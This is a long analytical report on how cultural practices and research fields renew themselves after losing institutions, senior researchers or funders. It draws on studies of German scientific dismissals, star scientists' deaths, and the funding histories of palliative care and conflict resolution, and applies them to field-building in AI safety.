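Throsby then borrowed from environmental policy. In 1987 a UN commission chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. In an interview, "la Caixa" Foundation's *No matter what the economy does, art and culture will continue*, Throsby describes culturally sustainable development as using cultural resources for our own needs without endangering the culture's continuation. He thinks it is easier to specify through principles than to define:

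- **Fairness between generations.** People should look after cultural resources so that later generations can use them.
- **Fairness within the present generation.** Everyone should have access to culture without discrimination, and artists should be free to express themselves.
- **Diversity.** Policy should protect a variety of cultures.
- **Precaution.** Decision-makers should take special care before allowing losses that nobody can reverse, such as the death of a language.
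- **Interconnection.** Culture, the economy, society and the environment affect each other, so policy shouldn't treat any of them alone.

Throsby proposed in 2017 that governments could judge a cultural policy by how well it fits principles like these. Suppose a ministry spends its whole music budget on one opera house. If the house trains singers, the policy may do well on fairness between generations. But it does badly on diversity, and if most people can't afford a ticket, it does badly on access too. The principles show the trade-off, but the ministry still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

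In environmental economics, weak sustainability allows other kinds of capital to make up for the loss of natural capital, while strong sustainability doesn't. Throsby's *On the Sustainability of Cultural Capital* derives a strong rule for culture. A country that let its theatres decay and built hospitals of equal value would satisfy the weak rule but break the strong one. Arguments over incumbents are usually about replacing one theatre company with another. Neither rule helps much there, because the answer depends on whether the new company can do what the old one did.

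Conservation also costs money. The economist Alan Peacock pointed out that spending on heritage for future generations leaves less for the present one, and nobody knows what those future generations will want. A society can't keep everything, and the goal "sustain our culture" is no guide to choosing what to keep.

### What an assessor would record

The most detailed attempts to measure the health of a practice come from music. Huib Schippers led a five-year project, funded by the Australian Research Council, on nine musical traditions, including Mexican mariachi, Korean samulnori percussion and Indian ragas. The World Economic Forum's *How we can support the world's rich musical diversity* (2017) reports that they ranged from very vibrant to unlikely to survive this century. Schippers argues in *Cities as Cultural Ecosystems* that cultural practices are processes in changing surroundings,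 and that policy shouldn't treat them as artefacts.

*Sustainable Futures for Music Cultures* (Schippers and Grant, 2016) examined all nine through the same five domains. Catherine Grant had separately developed a measure with twelve factors, most graded from zero to five. The table shows what an assessor might record in each domain and which of Grant's factors roughly match it.

| Domain | What an assessor might record | Closest of Grant's factors |
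|---|---|---|
| Systems of learning music | Who teaches whom, at what age, by ear or from notation | Transmission between generations; knowledge and skills |
| Musicians and communities | How musicians earn a living; who else takes part | Change in the number of proficient musicians; change in the number of people engaged |
| Contexts and constructs | Where and why people perform; what they think is authentic or prestigious | Change in the music; change in performance settings; attitudes of the community; attitudes of outsiders |
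| Infrastructure and regulations | Instruments, venues, copyright, subsidies, taxes | Infrastructure and resources; government and institutional policies |
| Media and the music industry | Recordings, broadcasts, paying audiences | Response to mass media; documentation |

Grant drew on a framework that linguists made for UNESCO to identify endangered languages. In both frameworks, a five for transmission means the language or genre is safe. The linguists gave a three to a language that children no longer learn at home as their mother tongue, and a zero to one with no speakers left. Nearly everyone in a community speaks its language, but a genre can flourish with a few dozen specialists, so Grant's factors for musicians and participants record how their numbers are changing.

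The grades should stay separate because a total can hide a decline in one of them. Suppose a town builds a hall for its local fiddle music, and the grade for infrastructure rises from two to five. Over the same period, children stop learning the fiddle, and the grade for transmission falls from five to two. The total is unchanged, but in forty years there may be nobody left to play the music. "Language Vitality and Endangerment", the UNESCO framework, advises against simply adding up the grades. Grant's twelve factors don't include the number of organisations that survive, although a closure could lower the grades for several of them.

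Researchers have used the measure outside the original project. A study in the Finnish music education journal *Musiikkikasvatus* (2024) used it to examine traditional-instrument lessons in Madeira's schools. Grant (2022), in *Mapping Musical Vitality*, considered whether it could help funders decide where to spend when combined with two other tools. Todd Saurman, who had worked with many indigenous groups in Asia, reviewed Grant's book on the measure in *Music Endangerment* (2016) and doubted that any standardised approach to supporting music could work. His doubt seems strongest where a funder wants to rank traditions against each other, since a score of three for attitudes in one village may not mean the same as a three in another. It has less force where the same people grade one tradition every ten years.

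### Ecology and adaptive resilience in the arts

In *The Ecology of Culture* (2015), a report for the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council, the British writer John Holden divided culture into three overlapping spheres: publicly funded, commercial and homemade. The homemade sphere includes amateur choirs and people who post their own films online. People, ideas and money move between the spheres. An actor might begin in an amateur youth theatre, learn the trade at a subsidised company and then earn a living in television. A count of subsidised theatres would miss the youth theatre and the television work.

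Holden also described four roles. Guardians look after the culture of the past, as museums do. Platforms, such as theatres and galleries, show work. Connectors bring people and resources together, and nomads are the artists and audiences who move among the rest. These roles can help a funder think about closures. If a town loses one of its four small venues, performers can probably use the other three, but if it loses its only connector, all the venues may stay open with less and less to put on. Holden's account is qualitative, though, so a funder can't use it to work out how many closures a sector could take.

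Mark Robinson, a former director at Arts Council England, the country's main public arts funder, drew on Holling's ecological resilience in *Making Adaptive Resilience Real* (2010). He defined adaptive resilience as "the capacity to remain productive and true to core purpose and identity" while absorbing disturbance and adapting to changed circumstances. He described a cycle in which organisations grow, consolidate, release what they have built up and reorganise. He also listed eight characteristics of resilience, which are either resources, such as a shared purpose, strong networks and predictable income from several activities, or skills, such as good leadership and preparing for disruption.

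Robinson was interested in both the arts sector and individual organisations, but the definition fits organisations better. A theatre has a core purpose and can ask whether it is still true to that purpose, whereas a sector contains organisations with rival purposes and may stay productive because some of them are replaced by others.

Funding one level can also take money from the other. Suppose a funder supports ten theatres that each cost £1 million a year to run, and spends £5 million helping them all build reserves worth six months of costs. Each theatre would be much safer and would score better on Robinson's list. But the same £5 million could have given twenty new companies £250,000 each, so whether the sector is more resilient depends on what those companies would have become.

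### The Ford Foundation's orchestras

In 1966, the Ford Foundation began a large experiment in protecting incumbents by committing $80.2 million to 61 American symphony orchestras, an average of about $1.3 million each. The total would be around $800 million in today's money. Most of it went into endowments, which Ford held in trust for ten years while paying the orchestras the income. The orchestras had to raise matching money, and could spend the rest of the grant in the early years.

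Besides helping orchestras survive, Ford wanted musicians to be able to live on their orchestra salaries, partly so that more talented young people would choose the career. It also wanted longer seasons and larger audiences. In the terms of the UNESCO Convention, the programme was meant to improve transmission by making existing orchestras better employers.

The orchestras raised pay and lengthened their seasons, and they still had these costs after the grants ended. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained the underlying problem in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma*, also published in 1966. A symphony takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did a century ago, while other industries produce more per worker every year. Orchestras have to raise wages roughly in line with those industries, so their costs grow faster than their output.

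A generous gift can fail to keep up with an arts organisation's growing deficit. As an invented example, suppose an orchestra spends $1 million a year and earns $600,000 from concerts. If costs grow by 6% a year and earnings by 4%, the gap widens from $400,000 to about $1.9 million in twenty years. An endowment of $1.3 million that pays out 5% would supply $65,000 in the first year.

The deficits did return. A 1992 study for the American Symphony Orchestra League by the consultancy the Wolf Organization put the industry's combined deficit at about $23 million for the 1990–91 season. The economist Robert Flanagan found in *The Perilous Life of Symphony Orchestras* (2012) that concert income persistently fell short of costs, in good economic times as well as bad. This doesn't prove that Ford's money was wasted, because there was no comparison group and some orchestras might have closed much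 sooner without the endowments.

Orchestral music sometimes continued in a city after its orchestra closed. The Denver Symphony collapsed in 1989 and the New Orleans orchestra in 1991, and musicians from each started a new one, the Colorado Symphony and the Louisiana Philharmonic. A count of surviving orchestras would show two losses, even though many of the same people kept playing much of the same music in the same cities. This recovery depended on the trained players in each city, whom the old orchestras had employed.

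### Landesman and the supply of art

In January 2011 Rocco Landesman, who chaired the US government's arts funder, the National Endowment for the Arts, told a theatre conference in Washington that there was too much supply and that, since demand wasn't going to increase, it was time to think about decreasing it. He had some evidence for this view. The number of nonprofit arts organisations had been growing, while the endowment's own survey found that the share of adults who had attended at least one of a standard set of arts events in the past year fell from 39.4% in 2002 to 34.6% in 2008.

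Many people in the theatre heard a threat to small companies. Ian David Moss, who ran the arts policy site Createquity, replied in "Supply Is Not Going to Decrease (So It's Time to Think About Curating)" that people make art whether or not it pays, so a funder can't reduce the supply much by withholding grants. He argued that attention had become scarce, and he wanted better ways of finding the best work.

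The arts researcher Diane Ragsdale suggested that the problem might be the size of some organisations as well as the total number. The distribution of money gives this some support. Holly Sidford's *Fusing Arts, Culture and Social Change* (2011) reported that arts nonprofits with budgets above $5 million were less than 2% of the total but received 55% of all contributions, gifts and grants. A funder who wanted less supply might free more money by shrinking one big institution than by closing a hundred tiny theatres.

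Landesman's figures measured audiences, and audience size is a poor measure of transmission. A theatre that sells forty seats a night may be where several directors learn their job. But his worry about crowding is reasonable. If too many companies share the same grants, they may all pay so badly that people leave before they are experienced enough to teach anyone. Organisational ecologists expect this kind of competition in a crowded population, but attendance surveys can't show whether American theatre had reached that point.

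### Cuts, and what newcomers need

One objection to ecological language is that it can make a political decision, such as ending a grant, look like a natural event, such as a drought. In England, for example, the government announced a cut of about 30% to Arts Council England's budget over four years in October 2010, a few months after Robinson's paper. In March 2011 the council chose its new portfolio of funded organisations, dropping 206 that had been receiving regular funding and admitting 110 new ones.

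There was only about one newcomer for every two organisations that lost their funding, and the budget was shrinking. Someone could still describe this as healthy turnover, and the newcomers may well have deserved their places. Losing a grant isn't the same as closing, so these figures don't give a closure rate, but they show why anyone claiming renewal needs to report the total budget along with the number of entrants. Funders can abuse Robinson's idea in a similar way, by telling an organisation to become more resilient when they mean it should manage with less.

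The other objection is that newcomers often depend on the institutions they might replace. Young musicians take lessons from orchestra players, and small theatre companies borrow rehearsal rooms from large ones. *Cultural sustainability as a strategy for the survival of museums and libraries* (Loach, Rowley and Griffiths, 2017) connects the survival of these institutions to the sustainability of culture. When a library closes, its users lose a collection that a new organisation could not assemble quickly.

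This is a good argument for institutions that train people or open their doors to them, but not for large institutions that do neither. It is also convenient for institutions seeking money. A funder could ask how many outsiders used an institution's rooms last year and where its former trainees work now, though those trainees might have entered the field anyway. Neither Holden nor Robinson compared towns that lost a major institution with similar towns that kept one, which would test more directly how much newcomers need it.

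## What happened in other sciences when researchers died, were dismissed or left

Economists have compared researchers who suddenly lost a colleague or teacher with similar researchers who didn't, following both groups for years.

The suddenness matters because most departures have reasons that may also affect the colleagues who remain. A professor may resign because grants are drying up or because the best students have started going elsewhere. If the remaining colleagues then publish less, the resignation may be a symptom of the decline rather than its cause. A fatal heart attack is unrelated to the prospects of the victim's research topic, so a decline that follows one is much more likely to have been caused by the death.

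Suppose the collaborators of a scientist who died published 5.0 papers a year before the death and 4.4 after it. Over the same years, the collaborators of a similar scientist who lived went from 5.0 to 4.8, perhaps because they were getting older. The first group's output fell by 0.6 papers a year and the second's by 0.2, so the estimated loss from the death is 0.4 papers a year, or 8%. Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that without the death, both groups' output would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the trends matched before the death, but not whether they would have continued to match afterwards.

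### German science after 1933

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, German mathematics had lost 41 of its 224 professors, or 18%. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) shows that Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while 15 of the 33 departments lost none. The dismissed professors were 43 years old on average, compared with 50 for those who stayed, and had contributed 47% of the field's publications, weighted by citations.

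The universities stayed open, so a count of surviving institutions would have shown no damage. But when the Nazi education minister asked the mathematician David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics in Göttingen was doing without its Jewish influence, Hilbert answered that there was really no mathematics there any more.

Waldinger used the dismissals to study how much professors affect their doctoral students' careers. He collected data on the careers of 690 people who earned mathematics PhDs in Germany between 1923 and 1938, and rated each department by the citations to its professors' earlier articles. He then compared students in departments whose ratings changed because of the dismissals with students in unaffected departments.

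When a department's rating fell by one standard deviation, its students became 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal and 10 points less likely ever to become full professors. These are large effects, since only 24% of all the students published in a top journal and 19% became full professors. Some of the careers ran into the 1980s, so the damage to training lasted for decades. According to Inside Higher Ed, the students who suffered most had highly cited supervisors.

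These numbers don't measure the effect of losing one professor. In some departments the rating rose, because the professors who had to leave were less cited than those who stayed. The effects also depended on how quickly departments filled the vacancies. Dismissed professors who had held chairs were officially in early retirement, and the German states didn't want to pay a pension and a successor's salary at the same time. There were also few suitable candidates without a job. Most of the posts stayed empty for years, so the study can't show how students would have done if good successors had arrived within a year.

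Losing scientists harmed their colleagues less than their students. In a companion paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) followed all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no difference in output between scientists who lost colleagues in their own department and those who didn't, even when he counted only colleagues in the same speciality, such as other theoretical physicists.

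Losing a coauthor of average quality, wherever that coauthor worked, reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Mathematicians wrote too few papers together for a similar estimate. The whole effect came from pairs who had written together in the four years before the dismissal. The abstract of the 2012 journal version includes only the result for local colleagues, so the coauthor figures deserve somewhat less weight.

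The third study, Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), compares the effects of losing scientists and losing facilities. Allied bombs destroyed many university facilities during the war, but they did not fall mainly on the departments that had lost staff, so Waldinger could estimate the two effects separately. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect was still visible in 1980, almost fifty years after the dismissals. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered.

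A department that loses a star scientist can decline for decades, even if the scientists who stay are as productive as before. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* attributes this to recruitment, because stars attract other successful scientists and a department without them misses some later hires.

Most of the dismissed scientists continued their work in other countries. A very small minority of the mathematicians stayed in Germany, and most of these died in concentration camps or killed themselves. Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2022) found in *Persecution and Escape* that academics with more ties to people who had emigrated in 1933 and 1934 were more likely to get out themselves.

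Other countries therefore gained some of what Germany lost. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger estimated in 2014 that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the research fields of émigré chemists, compared with the fields of other German chemists. The increase came mainly from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields, as inventors already working there didn't become much more productive. The dismissals moved some of the best chemistry teachers from one country to another, so studies that look only at the departments they left would overstate the damage to the field.

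### What collaborators lose when a star dies

Deaths are a cleaner test, because scientists who are dismissed or leave can still teach elsewhere. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57, while they were still doing research. They found 5,267 of these scientists' collaborators on the faculty of American medical schools and matched nearly all of them to similar people whose eminent coauthor was still alive.

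After a star's death, the collaborators' output fell by about 8%, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited. Their output of papers written without the star fell by about 5%. The drop became statistically clear after three or four years, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign of recovery. They also assigned random dates of death to stars who had not died and found no effect on those stars' collaborators, which suggests that the method doesn't produce declines by itself.

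Stars had an average of 47 collaborators each, so a loss of 5% to 8% per collaborator adds up to the work of between two and four average collaborators. This doesn't include whatever the star would have published.

Losing a teammate's skills seems a weak explanation for the decline, because half of the pairs had written only one paper together, and on average their last joint paper was nine years old. Close and recent collaborators did somewhat worse than the rest, but the difference was small and could have been chance. Azoulay and colleagues also tested whether stars had been helping their collaborators get funding. Collaborators of stars who sat on grant panels fared no worse than others, and neither did collaborators of stars with especially large grants. The biggest losses were among collaborators who worked on the same topics as the star, and collaborators of heavily cited stars also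 appeared to lose more.

They concluded that the star had been a source of ideas. This seems plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and they couldn't rule out that some stars had influence with journal editors. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Waldinger's finding that only recent coauthors suffered. The results may differ because the scientists lost different kinds of coauthor. Waldinger's figure is for losing a coauthor of average quality, who may be useful mainly as a partner on the current project, whereas people can keep drawing on a star's ideas long after their last joint paper.

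A study of ordinary inventors supports this reading. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell used American tax and patent records to follow the co-inventors of people who died young. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors earned 4% less than similar inventors who had not lost a co-inventor, and their citation-weighted patents were 15% lower. The losses came from close-knit teams that had built up a way of working together. A research organisation that closes and scatters its staff could destroy that way of working, even if they all quickly find other jobs in the field.

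Helpfulness, as well as fame, can make a scientist hard to replace. Alexander Oettl studied the deaths of immunologists, using acknowledgements in other people's papers to identify the helpful ones. According to Waldinger's summary, losing a helpful coauthor also did a lot of harm. In a field where much of the mentoring is informal, a list of the most cited people would therefore leave out some of those whose loss would hurt most.

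### Room for outsiders

Azoulay and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that when one circle of researchers shrinks after a death, another might expand to take its place. The physicist Max Planck had made a similar point, which people usually shorten to "science advances one funeral at a time". Azoulay and Graff Zivin tested the idea with Christian Fons-Rosen in "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019).

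This time they followed research topics instead of people. They took 452 eminent life scientists who died before the end of their careers, and used the papers each had published shortly before death to define small subfields. They compared these with matched subfields whose eminent scientist was still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published about a fifth less in the subfield, while everyone else published about 8% more. These additional papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

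The entrants were mostly from other fields, not rivals of the star within the subfield. Stars seem to have discouraged outsiders while they were alive, probably because outsiders saw little point in challenging someone who dominated the topic. Stars seldom seem to have blocked them directly, since few of the 452 were in a position to control grants or journals when they died. After a star's death, fewer outsiders entered if the subfield was tightly knit or the star's collaborators held influential posts.

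So a star's death can hurt the collaborators and still help the subfield. Suppose collaborators publish 20% less and everyone else publishes 8% more. If collaborators wrote 10% of the subfield's papers, the total rises by about 5%. If they wrote half, it falls by 6%, and if they wrote about 29%, it stays the same. This calculation counts all papers equally, so it leaves out the fact that newcomers' papers are cited more, and any valuable work that only the star's circle could have done.

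George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union after a wave of emigration began in 1992. Those who lost a top collaborator became less productive, but the departure of competitors working on the same topics made a mathematician more productive, because it freed up some of the limited jobs and attention.

The extra output from outsiders is good evidence that a field can survive the loss of its leaders, but weaker evidence that it would benefit from pushing them out. The life sciences had a huge supply of trained people in neighbouring subfields and a government agency that kept awarding grants after each death. A young field that lacks either might lose the collaborators' output and gain nothing in return. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that measuring the effects of a star's death leaves out what the field gained while the star was alive.

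### AI professors who left for industry

None of these studies counts new organisations. The closest study that does is "Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship" (2024), by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin. It compares universities that lost more AI professors to industry between 2004 and 2018 with those that lost fewer, and counts the AI start-ups that each university's students later founded.

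Students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant for departures of tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI. In an earlier version of the paper, departures four to six years before a student graduated had the strongest effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in tenured professors' departures in that period reduced the number of future AI founders in a graduating class by about 13%.

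Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the students learned less about AI. The timing fits, since a doctoral student who graduated in 2018 would have started at about the time of a departure in 2013. But professors choose when to leave, so their departures are weaker evidence of cause than sudden deaths. A boom in AI hiring could have drawn professors out of universities and also led their students to take well-paid jobs instead of founding companies. Gofman and Jin found that shocks to particular cities or universities were unlikely to explain the pattern, but a boom that affected the best-connected AI departments everywhere would be harder to rule out.

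The study also follows only the students left behind, not the people the professors went on to work with. A professor who moves to a company may train a dozen junior researchers there, and some of them may found companies. The total number of new companies could then stay the same or rise while the old university's share falls. The same problem arises with the German dismissals, because chemists who stopped teaching in Germany attracted new researchers in America.

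The result suggests that when a university AI safety group loses its senior researcher to a frontier lab, it will produce fewer founders some years later. But the founders in the study were starting companies, and a safety nonprofit needs a donor more than a product. Technical knowledge may also matter less for a founder who writes policy than for one who has to convince investors that a new algorithm works. The study is still a reason to expect a decline in AI safety foundings, but the 13% figure shouldn't be applied to the field.

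### Ordinary turnover

Deaths and dismissals are rare, and far more researchers leave without anyone noticing. Staša Milojević, Filippo Radicchi and John Walsh measured these departures in "Changing demographics of scientific careers" (2018), using the publication records of more than 100,000 scientists in astronomy, ecology and robotics. They grouped scientists by when they first published and calculated how long it took for half of each group to stop publishing.

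It took 35 years for half of the scientists who started in the 1960s to leave, but only five years for half of those who started around 2010. Careers shortened in all three disciplines. If people left at a constant rate, annual losses would have risen from 2% to 13%, and the share still publishing after ten years would have fallen from 82% to 25%. These conversions are rough because people are more likely to leave early. But if retention fell that much, a mentor's reproduction number would drop by more than two-thirds unless something else in the formula rose to make up for it.

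Scientists' roles also changed. The share who were only ever supporting authors on papers rose from 25% to 60%. Large projects need many people to run instruments and analyse data. Some of these people never expected to run a laboratory, while others may have wanted to but found no post. Publication records don't separate the two groups, and someone who moves to a company and stops publishing appears in them as having left science.

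At the later rate, a group of newcomers would lose about 24% of its members in two years, yet astronomy and ecology kept growing. German mathematics lost 18% of its professors in two years, and the damage lasted for decades. The people who leave astronomy today are mostly junior, and a large supply of graduates can replace them, while the German dismissals removed many of the people who trained the graduates. An attrition rate for a whole field is therefore nearly useless unless it counts mentors and newcomers separately.

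Researchers who published more early in their careers stayed longer on average, but neither their early productivity nor the citations to their early work reliably predicted whether a particular person would stay. A funder who backed a few outstanding newcomers to secure the next generation of mentors would probably lose many of them and overlook others who would have stayed.

### A young field with few senior people

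These results rest on fewer independent sources of evidence than there are papers. Waldinger's studies all use the same dismissals, and Azoulay's two studies use heavily overlapping lists of scientists. All of these studies cover established sciences, in which a senior researcher's students already had jobs and many people in neighbouring fields could take over.

AI safety has few senior researchers, and a small group may be coauthors or mentors on a large share of the work in a research direction. Based on the figures above, a subfield shrinks after losing its star if the star's collaborators write more than about 29% of its papers. That share would be unusual in the life sciences but is quite possible for a safety topic that only three or four groups study. Losing a leading researcher could then harm the topic more than *Superstar Extinction* and its sequel suggest, at least until outsiders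 arrive.

The people left behind in AI safety are also younger. Azoulay and colleagues found that the loss was larger the younger a collaborator was when the star died, and was indistinguishable from zero for people more than 25 years past their degree. Hardly anyone has worked on AI safety for that long. But many safety researchers first had careers in other parts of computer science, and they may be able to fall back on the skills and contacts they gained there.

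Whether outsiders take up a departed researcher's topic depends partly on whether funding remains. When a life scientist died, the National Institutes of Health still had the money it would have spent on that scientist's next grant, and anyone with a good proposal could apply. A safety donor may have been backing a particular person. If that person dies or retires, the donor might fund another researcher on the same topic, or might move on to something else, in which case the vacancy would attract nobody. Outsiders also need to see the topic as theirs to work on, and the weak links between researchers in AI safety and AI ethics suggest that some of the nearest outsiders would stay away.

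Departures in AI safety are usually job moves rather than deaths. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab's safety team for a nonprofit, for example, can still answer emails, review papers and supervise someone new, so estimates based on sudden deaths probably overstate the effect on collaborators. But a move also leaves less room for outsiders than a death does, because they still have to compete with the leading figure. For the trainees left behind, a move may be nearly as harmful as a death, because they lose the person who checked their work every week.

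Finally, both the harm and the renewal were slow. Collaborators' output took three or four years to fall clearly, and the outsiders needed time to learn a new topic and publish on it. A funder who expects the decisive years of AI development to be over by 2030 would see only part of either effect by then. Evidence about the first year or two is probably the most relevant to that funder, because that is when the star's unfinished projects and unsupervised students need someone to take them on. None of these studies was designed to measure how well that goes.

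## Histories of fields that funders built and then left

When an eminent life scientist died, the National Institutes of Health still had money for whoever took up the topic. A young field may depend on a single foundation for much of its money, and often has no other source to turn to if that foundation leaves. Palliative care lost a major funder in 2003 and conflict resolution lost one in 2004, long enough ago to see what happened next. Nuclear policy lost its largest funder in 2023.

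### What consultants look for in a strong field

The James Irvine Foundation, a Californian grantmaker, asked the nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan for a way to assess the strengths and needs of a field. Bridgespan's *The Strong Field Framework* (2009) lists five components:

- a shared identity, meaning that people in the field agree on its purpose and core values
- standards of practice, with respected training and credentials
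- a knowledge base, with researchers who can show that the work achieves its aims
- leadership and grassroots support
- funding and supporting policy, ideally with money from government, donors and companies

An assessor interviews people from every part of the field, including its critics, and records strengths and weaknesses under each heading. Bridgespan first did this for "multiple pathways", a movement to combine academic and career education in California's high schools. It found good evidence that individual schools had succeeded, but there were too few trained teachers to meet demand, and few practitioners thought of multiple pathways as their main field.

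Bridgespan took its five components from existing frameworks and refined them while interviewing more than 60 people about one field, multiple pathways. The list may be sensible, but Bridgespan didn't test whether fields with all five last longer than fields without them.

*Field Building for Population-Level Change* (Farnham, Nothmann and colleagues, 2020) drew on a broader six-month study of more than 35 fields and interviews with more than 30 leaders. It lists five characteristics of a field, which are a knowledge base, a varied set of actors, a shared agenda, resources, and infrastructure, meaning the organisations that connect everyone else. It also describes three phases, in which a field emerges, forms, and then evolves and sustains itself. Few of the fields had reached the third phase, though the researchers considered palliative care one of the closest to having an effect on the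 whole population. However, they already knew how the fields had fared when they looked for what the successful ones had in common.

Bridgespan's *Six Field Building Characteristics* adds a sixth item, the field's relationship with public-sector systems, which seems useful because governments outlast most grant programmes. But all these lists describe a field at one moment, so a field with respected credentials and ten famous leaders would score well even if all ten were about to retire with nobody to replace them.

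### Palliative care

Palliative care relieves pain and other symptoms in people with serious illnesses and supports their families. Few American doctors learned how to provide it in 1994, when the financier George Soros started the Project on Death in America, prompted partly by the deaths of his parents. He gave its board $15 million for three years and almost complete freedom. Clark recounts in *A history of the project on death in America* that the board later proposed a shrinking budget that would have ended the project after six years. Soros's foundation instead funded it for nine years, and its grants came to $45 million.

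In the first three years the board received more than 2,000 applications and funded 122 projects, in fields from medicine to philosophy. Some led to nothing further. The board gradually concentrated on training, which received more than half of the total funding. It reasoned that medical students copy the senior doctors around them, so hospitals needed respected people who practised palliative care.

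The main programme, Faculty Scholars, paid promising clinicians and academics up to $76,500 a year to run a project and develop as leaders. According to *Transforming the Culture of Dying*, a 2004 report by the funder, Open Society Institute, the programme supported 87 people for $13.4 million, or about $154,000 each. That was a large group for the field, since even when the funder's project ended, fewer than 100 of the more than 100,000 people teaching at American medical schools specialised in palliative care.

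The scholars later won more than $113 million for research, teaching and new programmes, over eight times what the project had spent on them. The project may not have caused all of this, because the board chose people who were likely to succeed and other foundations were funding the same field. Comparing the scholars with applicants who narrowly missed out would have given a better estimate of the project's own effect.

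In 2002 Soros announced that he was reorganising his foundations, and the project had to close by the end of 2003. The Open Society Institute acknowledged that the project had neither finished its work nor failed at it, and that it was leaving behind a "vibrant but still fragile field". The main exit grants went to six organisations and totalled $2 million, less than 5% of what the project had spent. The American Academy of Hospice and Palliative Medicine, a professional body for doctors, received $1.2 million, partly to keep the scholars' network going and recruit other donors to pay for fellowships. Groups representing nurses, social workers and hospices got $200,000 each, and a Harvard course for medical teachers got $100,000.

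The last $100,000, which may have mattered most, went to the American Board of Hospice and Palliative Medicine to set standards for fellowships and begin applying for palliative medicine to become a subspecialty. The bodies that oversee medical specialties and training approved the subspecialty in 2006, and formal certification began in 2008. Hospitals could now run accredited fellowships, and employers had a standard qualification to ask for. Doctors could at first qualify through experience, but since 2012 new candidates have had to complete an accredited fellowship. Those who qualify can later supervise fellows, so the specialty has a regular way of producing mentors.

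Jobs in palliative care depend less on philanthropy than training places do. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has covered hospice care since the 1980s, and it pays doctors who see patients for palliative care. But since 1997 it has capped the number of trainee posts it supports at most hospitals, so many hospitals pay for palliative fellows from their own budgets or from donations.

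Soros's network, now called the Open Society Foundations, claims that more than 75% of American hospitals with over 50 beds have palliative care centres, compared with none in 1993. The starting figure looks too low, because Kathleen Foley, the project's director, was already chief of the pain and palliative care service at a New York cancer hospital when she was appointed in 1994. Even so, the growth has been very large. It is harder to tell how many jobs it created, because a hospital's service might be anything from a single nurse to a full team.

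Clark thinks the project was necessary but not sufficient for changing how Americans die. "Necessary" is hard to justify, because he also finds the project's impact difficult to separate from that of other funders. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, for example, spent $28 million on a single study of how seriously ill Americans were treated. Palliative care lost one important donor in 2003 but kept others, so its history doesn't show what would have happened if all of them had left at once.

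### Conflict resolution

Conflict resolution uses negotiation, mediation and diplomacy to help opposing sides reach agreement. It was already an academic field when the Hewlett Foundation, a Californian grantmaker, began funding it in 1984. Louis Kriesberg's history, *The Conflict Resolution Field*, traces one early group to the University of Michigan, where a journal began in 1957 and a research centre opened in 1959. The centre closed in 1971, but the journal is still published and other universities later opened their own centres. The field had therefore survived the closure of a leading institution before Hewlett began funding it.

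The Hewlett Foundation's *Supporting the Study and Practice of Conflict Resolution* puts the foundation's spending on the field at $160 million over twenty years. The foundation made almost 900 grants to more than 320 organisations, an average of about $180,000 per grant. With several other large foundations, it helped build eighteen university centres that developed theory, along with organisations of practising mediators and professional associations to connect them. From 1992 it paid more attention to disputes over public policy and to international conflicts.

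Hewlett spent some of its final years of support reviewing what the field had learned. In 2002 two of the university centres, at George Mason University and the City University of New York, helped the foundation organise a conference. According to the CUNY Dispute Resolution Consortium's *DRC Hewlett Theory Center Conference Proceedings*, the organisers wanted to draw on practitioners' experience and challenge scholars to produce theories that met new needs. The next year the foundation gave Hofstra University $38,500 to identify gaps in the centres' research.

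The Hewlett Foundation's conflict resolution programme made its last grants in 2004. One of them gave a conference organiser $19,670 for training and advice on fundraising, according to the foundation's *National Conference on Peacemaking Conflict Resolution*. Such training can help an organisation find another donor, but only if other donors exist.

In *Twenty Years of Field-Building* (Hewlett Foundation, 2005), a review of the programme, David Kovick credited the grants with supporting almost every part of the field, including the emergence of "sustainable practitioner organizations". It was too early to know whether they were sustainable. Hewlett had awarded the twelve-month grant for fundraising training in July 2004, so at least one organisation was probably still using Hewlett's money when the review came out in May 2005.

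Two decades later, much of the field has other sources of income. George Mason's centre has grown into a school that awards degrees and charges tuition. Since 1998 a federal law has required every federal trial court to offer an alternative to ordinary litigation in civil cases. Many state courts send separating parents to mediators, and businesses pay mediators to settle commercial disputes.

Mediators have found it harder to get paying clients for public disputes, which Hewlett made a priority after 1992. A mediator who specialises in disputes over dams has to find an agency willing to pay, without the steady supply of cases that a divorce mediator can rely on. Lawrence Susskind, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started the Consensus Building Institute in the early 1990s without a business plan. He was sure it could help people in difficult conflicts straight away,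 and took some years to realise that they were slow to try anything new. Most didn't know what a neutral outsider could add. The institute was still operating twenty years later, but many officials and campaigners remain suspicious of mediators.

The United States also has no general licence for mediators. Courts may set requirements for the mediators they use, but almost anyone can advertise as one. A company can therefore make money from training mediators even if few of its graduates find regular work. Counting courses or graduates would overstate how well the field renews itself. A better measure would be how many of Hewlett's 320 grantees still exist and how many people they employ.

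### Nuclear policy

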